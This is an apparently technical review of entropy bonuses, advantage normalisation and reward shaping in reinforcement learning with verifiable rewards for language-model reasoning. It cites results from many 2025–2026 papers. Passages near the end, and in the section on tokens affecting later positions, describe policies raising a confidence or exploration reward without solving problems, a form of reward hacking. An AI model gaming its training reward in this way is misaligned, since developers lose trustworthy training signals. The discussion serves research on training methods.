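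*Rethinking Entropy Interventions in RLVR* shows that favouring high-entropy positions without distinguishing between their tokens does little to prevent entropy loss. On Qwen2.5-Math-7B, two methods that give larger advantages at such positions lost entropy faster than plain GRPO once entropy had begun to fall. The paper attributes this to larger advantages amplifying entropy changes in either direction.

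### How much reaches the tail?

Several papers object to entropy bonuses because the vocabulary is so large. In *Correlation-Aware Exploration for Long-Trace Reasoning*, Hu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) find that, on average, fewer than five of the 152,064 tokens in Qwen2.5-7B's vocabulary have a probability above one in a million. They then add up |1 + log p|, the absolute value of the derivative of entropy with respect to a token's probability. At most 10,000 tokens can have a probability of 0.0001 or more, so at least 142,064 must fall below that. Each of these contributes at least 8.2, for a total of more than 1.1 million.

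That total exaggerates the effect of training, because training changes probabilities through the logits. Hu and colleagues describe it as a diagnostic in probability space, and note that the real update also depends on the policy's derivatives and the optimiser. The softmax derivative multiplies the push on each token by its probability p_i, a factor missing from the total, so the push on any very rare token is tiny. For a given entropy H, the largest upward push goes to a token with probability e^(−1−H). At an entropy of 0.7 nats, this is about 0.18, well inside the middle of the range.

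Rare tokens gain probability mainly because the most likely token loses it. When the most likely token's logit falls, the softmax function distributes the lost probability among all the other tokens in proportion to their current probabilities. This happens under any bonus that lowers the most likely token's logit, even one that doesn't reward rare tokens.

The next table compares how the bonuses change token probabilities at one position, where the most likely token has probability 0.85, an alternative has 0.10 and fifty rare tokens have 0.001 each. The changes are first-order approximations in percentage points, for η = 1.

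| Detached bonus | Leader | Alternative | Fifty rare tokens | Share of the leader's loss going to rare tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| p(1−p) | +0.13 | −0.10 | −0.04 | Leader gains |
| −p log p | −0.10 | +0.10 | +0.004 | 4% |
| Band from 0.2 to 0.8 | 0 | 0 | 0 | No change |
| Band from 0.05 to 0.8 | −1.85 | +1.53 | +0.32 | 17% |
| −log p, equivalent to the entropy bonus | −7.35 | +5.41 | +1.94 | 26% |

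The size of each effect depends on the coefficient β, so the shares of released probability are more informative. At this position, −p log p is the most selective because it lowers the rare tokens' logits while barely lowering the leader's. The entropy bonus is the least selective, but it still moves nearly three quarters of the released probability to the alternative.

Giving even a little probability to invalid tokens can matter over a long answer. Huang, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *TRE*, argue that if each token has a chance ε of being invalid, an answer of T tokens remains coherent with probability (1 − ε)^T. With ε at 0.001, that probability is 60% for 512 tokens and 1.7% for 4,096. This estimate is pessimistic because it assumes that the model never recovers from a bad token.

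Their experiments with Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct agree with the direction of this argument. On the MATH benchmark, small entropy bonuses improved accuracy when answers could have at most 512 tokens, but every coefficient they tried reduced it at limits of 4,096 tokens or more. (They trained with PPO, an older algorithm from which GRPO derives.)

Strong entropy bonuses can flatten the distribution almost completely. *Rethinking Entropy Regularization in Large Reasoning Models* (2025) compares the probabilities of an answer's first token before and after training with a plain entropy bonus. Meaningful tokens held nearly all the probability before training, but afterward the distribution was almost uniform and many meaningless tokens ranked near the top. *Low-probability Tokens Sustain Exploration in Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Reward* also reports that an entropy bonus amplified irrelevant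 tokens.

Spreading probability evenly does much less harm when there are few actions. Mei and colleagues prove that policy gradient with entropy regularisation converges exponentially fast to the optimum of the regularised objective, which is a slightly randomised policy, while the error of plain policy gradient can shrink no faster than in proportion to 1/t, where t is the number of updates. *On Entropy Control in LLM-RL Algorithms* (2025) argues that this benefit disappears when the vocabulary is huge and few tokens are good, because an entropy bonus pulls every token towards the same tiny probability.

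One remedy is to measure entropy only among the most likely tokens. *On Entropy Control in LLM-RL Algorithms* does this with a set of top tokens that changes with the context. Huang and colleagues use either the top two tokens or the smallest set that holds 99% of the probability.

This removes the direct push on the tail, but the tail can still gain probability. At the position in the table, maximising the entropy of the top two tokens would still move about 18% of the probability lost by the top token to the fifty rare ones, because of the softmax sharing.

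*Beyond Entropy* (2026) uses second-order Rényi entropy, computed from the sum of squared probabilities, and argues that it is less sensitive to the tail. Maximising it amounts to adding a detached bonus proportional to 1 − p. This bonus still falls as probability rises, but unlike surprisal, it is bounded. At the same position, the tail's share would be only slightly smaller, at 22% compared with 26% for ordinary entropy.

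### Where the limits of a band must lie

If all the tokens are inside the band, or all are outside it, they get the same bonus and the expected push is zero. If the most likely token and some, but not all, of the others are inside, the bonus makes the most likely token even more likely. For example, with the 0.2 to 0.8 band and token probabilities of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, the average bonus is 0.9 and the expected pushes are +0.06, +0.03 and −0.09.

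In this example, the runner-up's logit rises, but for η = 1 its probability falls from 0.300 to 0.298, while the leader's rises from 0.600 to 0.614. *The Reasoning Boundary Paradox* (Nguyen, La and colleagues, 2025) analyses an equivalent case, in which two options earn a reward of 1 and the others earn nothing. It proves that the likelier of the two always gains probability. The other can lose probability because its logit gets a smaller push, in proportion to its lower probability.

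A band helps an alternative token against the most likely token only if the alternative is inside the band and the most likely token is outside it. This can't happen when the band is symmetric around 0.5. Suppose the band runs from 0.2 to 0.8. If the most likely token is below 0.2, every other token is too. If it is above 0.8, the other tokens together have less than 0.2, so none of them can be inside the band.

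The lower limit must therefore be less than one minus the upper limit. With a band from 0.05 to 0.8 and two tokens at 0.9 and 0.1, the bonus pushes the first down by 0.09 and the second up by 0.09. If the remaining 0.1 is instead split among a hundred tokens at 0.001 each, no token is in the band and nothing changes. This is an advantage over both −p log p, which would sharpen the distribution, and the entropy bonus, which would raise the probability of the unlikely tokens. But as soon as the top token drops below 0.8, it gets the band's bonus too.

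Nguyen and colleagues also examine maximum likelihood training, which directly increases the log-probabilities of both rewarded options, whether or not the policy samples them. It doesn't scale each push by p_i. At (0.6, 0.3, 0.1), with the first two rewarded, the pushes become −0.2, +0.4 and −0.2, so the second option gains probability. Giving sampled tokens inside the band a bonus of 1/p instead of 1 would have the same effect in expectation. The band's lower limit would cap this bonus, so with a limit of 0.05 it could never exceed 20.

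### Letting gradients flow through the bonus

All the results so far are for a detached bonus. Tang and Munos (2025), in *On a few pitfalls in KL divergence gradient estimation for RL*, explain that the full gradient of an average such as b̄ has two parts. The first, the detached push, comes from changing how often the policy draws each token. The second comes from changing each token's value and depends on the slope of b.

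The slope part follows the same expected-push formula, with b(p) replaced by p × b′(p), where b′ is the slope of b. For b(p) = p(1−p), this term is p(1−2p). Adding the two parts gives p(2−3p), which is negative when p is above two thirds. The results for the earlier three-token example differ sharply.

| Expected push for p(1−p), with η = 1 | Token at 0.6 | Token at 0.3 | Token at 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
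| Detached bonus | +0.014 | −0.002 | −0.013 |
| Slope part only | −0.055 | +0.044 | +0.011 |
| Both parts | −0.041 | +0.043 | −0.002 |

A seemingly minor coding choice can therefore reverse the effect on the leader. Adding the bonus to a detached advantage gives the first row. Adding b(p) for the sampled token as a separate term in the objective, and letting the software differentiate it, gives the second. The third requires both parts, which a programmer can include, for example, by computing Σ p × p(1−p) over the whole vocabulary and differentiating that sum.

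Including both parts doesn't produce general variety either. No token's bonus can exceed 0.25, so the average can't either, and it reaches 0.25 only when two tokens each have probability 0.5. Training on this objective alone would therefore make two tokens equally likely at every position, which is too random for the second half of a long word and too narrow where there are five good continuations. The combined curve p(2−3p) peaks at one third, so if every token's probability is below one third, expected entropy still falls.

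For surprisal, the detached part is already the complete expected gradient. The slope of −log p is −1/p, so p × b′(p) is −1 for every token, and the expected push from the slope part is zero. *EMA Policy Gradient* (2026) gives the corresponding result for KL divergence, where weighting each sampled token's gradient by its log-ratio to a reference yields the exact gradient on average.

Tang and Munos found that several open-source projects and papers differentiate sampled estimates of KL divergence directly. With the simplest estimate, this adds noise but no regularisation. In a test with 100 options, the divergence rose over time when it should have fallen, probably because the updates made the parameters drift at random. Differentiating the sampled surprisal as an exploration bonus would be the same mistake.

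### What the calculation leaves out

These results describe the average over all possible draws at one position. Training uses a finite number of rollouts, so a bonus with zero expected push still moves probabilities at random from step to step. Large batches reduce this noise. *On the Entropy Dynamics in Reinforcement Fine-Tuning of Large Language Models* measured an entropy factor that should average to zero when the policy learns from its own samples. In an actual training batch, its average was about a thousand times smaller than the same factor before centring, which supports using expectations to describe whole batches.

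The derivation also assumes fresh samples, no clipping and, like the formulas in the previous section, independent logits at every position. *Rethinking Entropy Interventions in RLVR* compared a similar one-position formula, which accounts for clipping, with measured entropy changes in three Qwen models and found rank correlations between 0.61 and 0.72. The formula is therefore a useful guide to direction but leaves much of the variation unexplained.

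Whether a bonus spreads probability out also depends on the type of update. Dai and colleagues prove that their surprisal bonus gives unfamiliar correct answers a larger relative increase than familiar ones. Their proof uses an idealised update that changes each answer's log-probability by η times its total reward, minus a constant. The change isn't scaled by the current probability p_i, so two tokens that earned the same bonus would keep the same probability ratio. Under ordinary gradient steps on logits, the ratio shifts towards the more likely token, as in the band example. A real network follows neither rule exactly because its parameters are shared.

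A token also affects every position after it. Tang and Munos show that using a separate loss for each token leaves this effect out of the gradient. If training credits a token with the bonuses from later in the answer, the model can increase its reward by choosing tokens that lead to text where more positions receive a large bonus, even if the bonus has no effect at the current position. A bonus averaged over the whole answer, like the one in *CDE*, creates this incentive.

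Finally, an update in the right direction may still be too small to be useful. *Mid-Training with Self-Generated Data Improves Reinforcement Learning in Language Models* (RRV, Dineen and colleagues, 2026) calculates how much one update changes the probability of the token it reinforces. If the token has probability 1 − ε and the remaining probability is spread over many other tokens, the change is about ηAε², or 0.0001ηA at a probability of 0.99. If the token is one of four equally likely options, the change is about 0.19ηA.

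The bonuses similarly weaken as a token becomes rarer. Under −p log p, a lone runner-up at 0.01 gains about 1/300 as much probability per step as one at 0.1. Such a bonus is much better suited to keeping an alternative from becoming rare than to bringing it back afterwards.

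## How does the bonus combine with a reward for the whole answer?

A method can add the bonus before or after GRPO compares the answers in a group, and it can apply the same rule or different rules to right and wrong answers. Even a bonus much smaller than the reward for a correct answer can determine the whole update when every answer in a group has the same outcome. Most published methods make the bonus depend on the outcome, through a cap or through different rules for right and wrong answers, but in some of them the bonus can still determine the whole update.

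### Four ways to combine them

Training can add the bonus to the answer's reward before normalisation, add it to each token's advantage after normalisation, multiply each token's advantage by it, or apply it only to correct answers. The table compares the resulting advantages for a bonus of p(1−p) with a coefficient of 1. In the mixed group, two of the eight answers are right, so without a bonus the advantage is +1.73 for right answers and −0.58 for wrong ones.

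In every row except the top one, the first number in each cell is for a token at p = 0.5 and the second is for one at p = 0.98. In the top row, all tokens in an answer share one advantage, so the cells compare answers whose average bonus is 0.06 with answers whose average is 0.05. This assumes the two kinds are equally common among the right answers and among the wrong ones.

| Combination | Right answer, mixed group | Wrong answer, mixed group | All eight right | All eight wrong |
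|---|---|---|---|---|
| Added to the answer's reward | +1.74, +1.72 | −0.57, −0.59 | +1, −1 | +1, −1 |
| Added to token advantages | +1.98, +1.75 | −0.33, −0.56 | +0.25, +0.02 | +0.25, +0.02 |
| Multiplied by token advantages | +0.43, +0.03 | −0.14, −0.01 | 0, 0 | 0, 0 |
| Added in right answers only | +1.98, +1.75 | −0.58, −0.58 | +0.25, +0.02 | 0, 0 |

In right answers, all the token-level methods favour the token with probability 0.5. In wrong answers, adding the bonus reduces that token's penalty, whereas multiplying by it puts nearly all the penalty on that token and very little on the confident one. A p(1−p) weight therefore concentrates training on medium-probability tokens without consistently favouring them.

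An added bonus can also turn a penalty into a reward, most easily on hard prompts. If only one of eight answers is right, each wrong answer has an advantage of −0.38. With a coefficient of 2, a token with probability 0.5 gets a bonus of 0.5, which would raise its advantage in a wrong answer to +0.12. If seven answers are right, the single wrong one has an advantage of −2.65, and the same bonus would raise it only to −2.15. The change of sign can matter because a group contains few draws and clipping treats positive and negative advantages differently. Averaged over many draws, only the differences between tokens' bonuses matter, as the previous section showed.

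Giving the bonus only to tokens in right answers avoids rewarding failed attempts, but it provides no signal when all eight answers are wrong. It still rewards noise tokens that happen to occur in right answers.

### How a difference of 0.01 becomes ±1

Suppose all eight answers are right and training adds the bonus to their rewards. Four answers have a bonus of 0.05 and four have 0.06. The rewards are then 1.05 and 1.06, with a mean of 1.055 and a standard deviation of 0.005, so the advantages are −1 and +1. A group with four right and four wrong answers would produce advantages of the same size, so training pushes down the four correct answers with the smaller bonus as hard as it would push down four wrong ones.

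*Self-Improvement with Auxiliary Rewards* (2026) shows that a smaller coefficient doesn't help in an all-correct group. The coefficient approximately cancels because it scales both the differences between rewards and their standard deviation. It matters only when the standard deviation is so small that the constant in the denominator dominates. In a group split evenly between correct and incorrect answers, the same bonuses would only change advantages of ±1 to ±1.01 or ±0.99. The gap between equally correct answers with higher and lower bonuses would be 0.02, compared with 2 in the all-correct group.

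The updates are also noisier. *RAGEN-2* (2026) proves that, after division by the standard deviation, the minimum squared error of the gradient estimate is inversely proportional to the variance of the rewards. Reducing the standard deviation from 0.5 to 0.005 would multiply this minimum by 10,000, other things being equal.

Normalisation can change where the policy settles as well as how noisy training is. *When Rewards Depend on the Group, GRPO Plays a Tournament* (2026) examines a bonus for giving different answers from the rest of the group, which should keep two answers in use. With groups of four, dividing by the standard deviation moved the policy's predicted settling point from 0.875 to 0.686, and a trained 9B model ended at 0.695.

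Several remedies are possible. *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number* (2026) explains that these three algorithms differ mainly in how they handle the standard deviation. Dr. GRPO doesn't divide by it, so the advantages in the all-correct example would be ±0.005. DAPO discards groups in which every answer has the same outcome. This works only if the filter uses only correctness, because total rewards that include the bonus will almost never be identical.

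Dropping the division can also cause problems. *GDPO* (2026) trained small Qwen2.5 models to call software tools, with one reward for correctness and another for format. Averaged over five runs, 76% of answers had the correct format under GRPO, and none did without the division. Normalising the two rewards separately raised the figure to 81% and also gave the highest accuracy. With a medium-probability bonus, separate normalisation would let the coefficient set the bonus's size again, so 0.01 would give ±0.01 in the example. However, a trivial difference in bonuses would still count as much as a large one.

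### Paying for length

Training has to sum or average a token bonus over the answer's tokens before adding it to the answer's reward. Summing favors longer answers. With a coefficient of 0.01 and a mean p(1−p) of 0.05, a 2,000-token answer gets a bonus of 0.01 × 0.05 × 2,000 = 1.0, which equals the reward for a correct answer. A wrong answer of 4,000 tokens would then get a total of 2.0, more than the 1.5 for a correct answer of 1,000 tokens.

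Averaging the bonus over tokens would add 0.0005 in each case, regardless of length. This would remove the direct reward for length, but the policy could still raise its average by changing the mix of tokens, for example by leaving out routine algebra, where nearly every token is near-certain.

Adding the bonus to token advantages doesn't directly reward length either, because each token gets only its own bonus. Even so, some of the token-level methods described below made answers much longer.

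### Why the shaping guarantee doesn't apply

In 1999, Ng, Harada and Russell showed how to add rewards without changing which policy is best. Their method, potential-based shaping, assigns a number Φ, the potential, to every state. At each step it pays

F = γΦ(next state) − Φ(current state),

where γ is the discount applied to later rewards. For a language model, the state is the prompt plus the text so far. Take γ as 1, and suppose the potential is 0 for the prompt, 0.3 after one step of reasoning, 0.7 after two and 0 at the end. The extra rewards are +0.3, +0.4 and −0.7, which add up to zero. Every other answer to the prompt also gets a total of zero, so shaping can reward progress earlier without changing which answer earns the most.

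A p(1−p) bonus is never negative, so later bonuses can't cancel earlier ones. Because each state contains all the earlier text, the running total of bonuses can serve as a potential Φ, with each bonus equal to the change in Φ. But this Φ ends at different values for different answers, and the guarantee requires the same final value for all of them.

The bonus also depends on the policy's own probabilities. The same token in the same text gets a bonus of 0.25 when p = 0.5, but only 0.09 once training has raised p to 0.9. The original guarantee assumes a potential that depends only on the state, not on the policy being trained. Detaching p from the gradient holds the bonus constant only during the current update.

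True potential-based shaping would have no effect if training summed its bonuses over each answer and added the total to GRPO's reward for that answer. The total is the same for every rollout in a group, so subtracting the group mean removes it.

Capping the bonus gives weaker protection. If the bonus is always smaller than the difference in reward between a right and a wrong answer, no wrong answer can outscore a right one. But the bonus can still determine which right answer training reinforces most, and normalisation can magnify small differences in score.

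### Capping the bonus

Cheng, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Reasoning with Exploration*, add a capped, detached entropy term to each token's advantage, giving

A + min(αH, |A|/κ).

With GRPO, α is 0.4 and κ is 2, so the term never exceeds half the size of the advantage. When the model chooses between two tokens with probabilities 0.6 and 0.4, H is 0.67 and the term is 0.27, which raises an advantage of +1.73 to +2.00 and one of −0.58 to −0.31. If only one answer in the group of eight is right, the wrong answers each have an advantage of −0.38. The cap limits their term to 0.19, so they still receive a penalty of at least 0.19. If all eight answers have the same outcome, the advantage is zero and so is the term.

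The method depends on the cap because, as the previous section showed, the detached entropy term would have no effect in expectation without it. Where the cap applies, the term is |A|/2. Adding it increases positive advantages by half and halves the magnitude of negative ones, which changes the expected update.

The ablation by Cheng and colleagues fits this explanation. On Qwen2.5-7B, GRPO alone averaged 48.4 over eight scores, a mix of single-attempt accuracy and pass@k on four benchmarks. The average was 48.5 with the uncapped term and 52.0 with the capped term. The cap applied to 84% of the terms at the start of training and 38% at the end.

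Much of the gain was in pass@k. Pass@256 on AIME 2024 rose from 46.7% to 56.7%, or three more problems out of 30, and pass@16 on MATH500 rose from 65.4% to 74.0%. Before reinforcement learning, the model had scored 66.7% and 88.8%, so the method recovered only part of what GRPO had lost. Entropy was slightly lower than in the GRPO run, so the method didn't work by raising it. The model became more certain when writing words such as "because" and "however", and its answers grew longer. With a 3B Llama model, the method barely changed GRPO's single-attempt accuracy and lowered pass@128 on AMC 2023 by 4.8 points.

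Dai and colleagues instead cap their surprisal bonus at a third of the size of the answer's reward. Their analysis uses rewards of +1 and −1, so with the bonus at full weight, a right answer receives between 1 and 1.33 and a wrong answer between −1 and −0.67. Right answers with high surprisal receive the highest rewards, and confident wrong answers receive the heaviest penalties. With rewards of 1 and 0, the same formula would give the bonus only to right answers, because the cap for wrong answers would be zero.

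This bonus is added before normalisation, so the cap doesn't stop normalisation from magnifying small differences. If four right answers have an average surprisal of 0.20 and the other four have 0.21, their advantages are still −1 and +1.

On Qwen3-4B-Base, the bonus raised average accuracy on four mathematics benchmarks from 48.2% to 50.6%, and pass@16 on AIME 2024 from 41.9% to 48.5%. These gains depended on removing the bonus partway through training. With a constant bonus, average accuracy stayed at 48.2%, pass@16 on AIME 2024 fell to 39.0%, and entropy kept fluctuating. Two schedules that reduced the bonus gradually gave averages of 48.7% and 49.7%.

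With the bonus, the model remained more confident in its right answers than in its wrong ones throughout training. With plain GRPO, this gap was present early in training but later disappeared.

### Different rules for right and wrong answers

Tan, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *GTPO and GRPO-S*, set each token's reward by comparing entropies across answers at the same token index. A token in a right answer earns 1 plus a bonus proportional to the entropy at its position. A token in a wrong answer earns −1 minus a penalty inversely proportional to that entropy. At each index, the bonuses average 0.1 across the right answers that reach it, and the penalties average 0.1 across the wrong answers that reach it.

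For example, suppose two right answers have entropies of 0.6 and 0.2 at their fiftieth tokens. Those tokens get 1.15 and 1.05. In two wrong answers with the same entropies, the fiftieth tokens get −1.05 and −1.15, so the more confident error gets the larger penalty.

GTPO then normalises the rewards for right and wrong answers separately, which could also cancel the reward for correctness. If each set includes zeros for tokens with the opposite outcome, as the definitions suggest, the four advantages are +1.09, +0.91, −0.91 and −1.09. Without the zeros, the shared reward of +1 or −1 would cancel, leaving advantages of +1, −1, +1 and −1, which depend only on entropy. The same would happen if every answer were right, because there would be no zeros to include.

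Tan and colleagues argue that GTPO has the same optimum as DAPO because it only redistributes reward among correct answers. But redistribution can change which correct answer earns the most. Their proof that this distortion disappears assumes that the correct answers' entropies become equal as training continues, so their guarantee is much weaker than the one for potential-based shaping.

The reported gains are large. On Qwen2.5-7B, GTPO reached 34.2% accuracy on AIME 2024 and 64.9% pass@32, compared with 28.4% and 46.0% for GRPO. GRPO-S, which gives one entropy-based reward to the whole answer, did about as well, so the token-level detail may not be responsible for the gains. Doubling its bonus coefficient from 0.1 to 0.2 reduced performance. The method also included a penalty for overlong answers that adapted to the difficulty of the problem.

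GTPO did much worse as a baseline in *IAPO*, by He, Zhu and colleagues (2026). With Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on MATH-500, GTPO's pass@32 was 65.0%, against 81.5% for DAPO and 70.0% for the model before training. Its answers averaged 453 tokens, compared with 331 for DAPO. The two papers used different starting models and training set-ups, which may explain the conflicting results, but GTPO's gains evidently don't carry over to every set-up.

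IAPO's own exploration term is +p for tokens in right answers and −p for tokens in wrong ones, where p is the token's probability. IAPO standardises these values within each answer, multiplies them by a coefficient and adds them to the token advantages. In a right answer whose token probabilities have a mean of 0.9 and a standard deviation of 0.2, a token at 0.5 gets −2 before multiplication by the coefficient, and one at 0.98 gets +0.4. In a wrong answer with the same probabilities, the two tokens get +2 and −0.4. He, Zhu and colleagues calculate that the term lowers entropy after right answers and raises it after wrong ones. In a test with a 0.5B model, larger coefficients could raise pass@32 substantially, but they also made answers much longer.

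Chen, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *Momentum for Reasoning*, use a similar rule in their method, ISPO. They select uncertain tokens whose probabilities training has already changed, then reward confidence in these tokens when the answer is right and uncertainty when the answer is wrong. A second signal measures how much the reasoning raises the probability of the final answer, and counts positively only when that answer is right.

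ISPO adds both signals before normalisation so that groups with identical outcomes still produce a gradient. The second signal varied in more than 95% of these groups. The resulting update may not be useful, though, because in an all-wrong group it can reinforce whichever wrong answer was most uncertain. With Qwen2.5-Math-7B, ISPO averaged 55.4% on five benchmarks, compared with 44.1% for GRPO. The baseline figures came from other papers, so differences in training may account for part of the gap.

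CDE, GTPO, IAPO and ISPO all penalise confident errors more than uncertain ones. In right answers, CDE and GTPO favour uncertainty, while IAPO and ISPO favour confidence. An added p(1−p) bonus resembles CDE and GTPO in right answers, and in wrong answers it softens the penalty on medium-probability tokens. A p(1−p) weight conflicts with all four methods in wrong answers, because it penalises medium-probability tokens the most and confident tokens very little.

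Gu, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Asymmetric Advantage Modulation Calibrates Entropy Dynamics in RLVR*, treat right and wrong answers differently without using token probabilities. If g is the fraction of right answers in a group, their method, AsymGRPO, assigns these advantages:

Right answer: ((1−g)/g)^a

Wrong answer: −(g/(1−g))^b

GRPO is the case where a and b are both 0.5. The best setting on Qwen3-4B was a = 0.9 and b = 0.4. When two of eight answers are right, this setting gives each right answer +2.69 and each wrong answer −0.64, compared with +1.73 and −0.58 under GRPO, so training reinforces rare successes more strongly.

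To separate the two effects, Gu and colleagues started from fixed advantages of +1 and −1, which gave an average accuracy of 53.7% on five math benchmarks. Scaling only the right answers' advantages, with a = 0.5, raised accuracy to 55.3%, kept entropy higher, and reduced the number of prompts on which every rollout failed. Scaling only the wrong answers' advantages lowered entropy but still raised accuracy, to 54.5%. A uniform entropy bonus raised entropy but did not noticeably reduce the number of prompts on which every rollout failed.

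These results suggest that entropy is more useful when it comes from reinforcing rare successes than when training adds it everywhere. The evidence for AsymGRPO's exact settings is weaker. AsymGRPO reached 59.4% accuracy, compared with 56.5% for GRPO, but GRPO with a higher upper clipping limit reached 58.8%. Changing b from 0.4 to 0.5 reduced AsymGRPO's accuracy to 56.6%.

### When confidence is the only reward

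When every answer in a group gets the same outcome reward, a bonus added before normalisation is effectively the only reward. Studies that remove the outcome reward show how this can go wrong over a full training run. Models in these studies were rewarded for high confidence or agreement between answers, not for medium probabilities, so the studies are a limiting case and don't test the proposal.

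He, Zuo and colleagues (2026), in *How Far Can Unsupervised RLVR Scale LLM Training?*, trained Qwen3-1.7B-Base on mathematics with five rewards of this kind. One rewarded agreement with the majority of the rollouts. At first, it improved accuracy as much as training on the true answers did, but accuracy then fell while the reward kept rising. Tuning delayed the collapse, but even the most stable settings failed after about 1,000 steps.

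Their theoretical explanation is that such rewards sharpen the policy's existing preferences. If the majority answer stays the same and each update makes it more likely, its probability approaches 1, whether or not it is correct. One test used average log-probability as the reward and trained separately on each of 25 problems. The model's answer changed between right and wrong on only three, and on the other 22 the model became more confident in its initial answer. This wasn't always harmful, since training on some problems that the model got wrong corrected its answers to two unseen problems.

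The form of the reward affected how training failed. Multiplying the token probabilities favoured short answers, because each extra token reduces the product. He, Zuo and colleagues suggest that averaging would probably reduce this bias. Averaging log-probability or negative entropy over tokens encouraged repetition, because repeated text is highly predictable.

Averaging over tokens did not prevent shortened answers or repetition in one study of programming problems. *When Do Intrinsic Rewards Work for Code Reasoning?* (Jin, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) tested four confidence rewards, all averaged over tokens, on a 1.5B reasoning model. Between steps 10 and 100, average answer length fell from about 7,300 tokens to between 731 and 1,049, and repetition increased sharply. With GRPO and test-based rewards, answers still averaged about 5,300 tokens at step 100.

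One of the four rewards briefly beat GRPO, reaching 16.6% on the coding benchmark LiveCodeBench at step 30, while GRPO reached 15.4% at step 100. None of the four sustained its early gains, and the worst fell to 9.3% by step 200. Early improvement is therefore poor evidence that a reward based on the policy's own probabilities is safe to keep using.

Unlike these rewards, a p(1−p) bonus alone wouldn't drive the policy to certainty. But the policy can increase the bonus without solving the problem, just as it can become more confident without solving it. Chen and colleagues point out that groups with identical outcomes become more common during training, because the answers to easy prompts become all correct while those to hard prompts remain all wrong. A bonus added before normalisation would therefore be the only source of reward differences in a growing share of groups, unless training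 removed those groups or reduced the bonus over time.

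## Can a token's probability tell a useful alternative from noise?

A token's probability can identify some noise, but medium probability is not a reliable sign of a useful alternative. When the model is confident about what comes next, tokens with probabilities below about 1% are often noise, and training tends to work better when it rewards them less. Above that level, probability is less informative. Words that open a new line of reasoning can have probabilities of a few percent or less, below the range that a medium-probability bonus rewards most. Many tokens inside that range are just different wordings of the same step.

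### Words that open a new line of reasoning

*Low-probability Tokens Sustain Exploration in Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Reward* argues that a token's probability partly indicates whether it is a useful alternative or noise. It focuses on words such as "wait", "but" and "perhaps", which can start a new attempt at a problem. In its opening example, a model has just written that the answer is 2, when the correct answer is 3. The most likely continuation, with a probability of 0.97, repeats the wrong answer. "Wait" has a probability of 0.03 and leads to the correct one.

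The paper compares five exploratory words ("but", "wait", "perhaps", "alternatively" and "however") with five tokens that seem irrelevant to mathematical reasoning ("cost", "fine", "balanced", "ere" and "trans"). It tracks both groups during GRPO training at positions where their probabilities are below 0.1. The exploratory words have the higher average probability throughout.

However, both averages are below 1%, so both groups are rare and one is just rarer. The averages also cover many positions where "wait" would be out of place, so they probably understate its probability where rechecking would help. The word lists also ignore context. "Cost" is a sensible word in a problem about prices, and "wait" adds nothing if the model writes it out of habit. *Low-probability Tokens Sustain Exploration in Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Reward* acknowledges that no threshold separates the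 two groups perfectly.

A rollout's outcome doesn't separate useful words from useless ones either. The exploratory words had very similar probability distributions in correct and incorrect rollouts. A "wait" in a failed answer may have been a reasonable attempt to check the work, but GRPO penalises it along with the rest of the answer.

Averages from step 256 of training on Qwen3-14B-Base put numbers on the earlier description of where these words occur:

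| Method | Mean probability when sampled | Mean entropy at those positions |
|---|---|---|
| GRPO | 0.91 | 0.16 |
| GRPO with an entropy bonus | 0.46 | 1.60 |
| Lp-Reg, the paper's method | 0.72 | 0.62 |

The entropy bonus brought these exploratory words closest to the peak of p(1−p), but it gave the worst accuracy of the three methods. At step 128, the model sampled the five irrelevant tokens 2,092 times with the entropy bonus, 324 times under plain GRPO, and 230 times under Lp-Reg. An exploratory word can therefore have a medium probability just because the whole distribution has flattened.

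### How Lp-Reg protects some rare tokens

Low-probability Regularization (Lp-Reg) protects selected rare tokens from being penalised out of existence. It starts by setting a noise threshold at each position:

τ = κ × the probability of the likeliest token.

In the main runs, κ is 0.02. Lp-Reg then builds a proxy distribution by setting every probability at or below τ to zero and scaling up the rest so they sum to 1.

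Suppose the likeliest token has probability 0.90, "wait" has 0.05 and fifty other tokens have 0.001 each. The threshold is 0.018, so the proxy removes the fifty rare tokens and raises the likeliest token to 0.947 and "wait" to 0.053. Both increase by the same proportion, about 5%, so the proxy favours them over the rare tokens but doesn't favour "wait" over the likeliest token.

A penalty for moving away from the proxy applies to a sampled token only if three conditions hold:

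- Its probability is among the lowest in the batch (the lowest 1% for Qwen3-14B-Base and 0.5% for Qwen2.5-32B-Base).
- Its probability is above τ, so the proxy keeps it.
- Its rollout has a negative advantage.

The penalty is the KL divergence Σ q log(q/p), where q is a token's probability in the proxy and p is its probability under the policy. It grows without limit as p approaches zero for any token that the proxy keeps. In the example, the penalty starts at 0.051. It would rise to 0.095 if further updates on the same batch cut the probability of "wait" to 0.01 and moved the difference to the leading token.

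When training uses each batch only once, Lp-Reg rebuilds the proxy from the current policy for every batch. The target for "wait" is then at most slightly above its current probability, and Lp-Reg stops protecting the word if that probability falls below τ. Lp-Reg therefore slows the loss of rare alternatives but can't restore those that have already fallen below τ.

The table gives average accuracy on five mathematics benchmarks with one update per batch, using the best checkpoint from each run.

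| Method | Qwen3-14B-Base | Qwen2.5-32B-Base |
|---|---|---|
| GRPO | 57.43% | 48.56% |
| GRPO with an entropy bonus | 50.40% | 23.32% |
| GRPO on the 20% of tokens with the highest entropy | 57.51% | 50.73% |
| Lp-Reg | 60.17% | 52.54% |

Lp-Reg also improved pass@8. On AIME 2025, the 14B model's best pass@8 was 65.0%, compared with 57.9% for GRPO. The entropy bonus with a coefficient of 0.002 made performance collapse sooner than under plain GRPO. A coefficient of 0.0001 avoided this but left accuracy slightly below GRPO's.

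Lp-Reg's advantage was less clear when training made eight updates per batch. It scored 57.08% and 50.60% on the two models, slightly below the best competing methods. In a separate run, Qwen2.5-32B-Base trained stably with Lp-Reg for 3,000 steps. The comparison runs on that model lasted at most 800 steps, so they don't show whether the other methods would have failed by 3,000.

To test which tokens need protection, the paper also applied the same penalty to the 1% of tokens with the highest entropy instead of the 1% with the lowest probability. This didn't improve on GRPO, and entropy collapsed after an early spike. A fixed threshold of the kind the paper suggests, such as 0.02, beat GRPO but did worse than the threshold that moves with the leading token.

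Removing the noise filter made entropy explode and accuracy collapse. This result is hard to interpret because, without a filter, a proxy built from the current policy would equal that policy, making the penalty zero. The paper's preprint indicates that this variant instead excluded tokens below the threshold from the update. If so, the collapse suggests that ordinary penalties on very rare tokens help keep their probabilities low, which fits the earlier calculation that penalising a valley lowers entropy.

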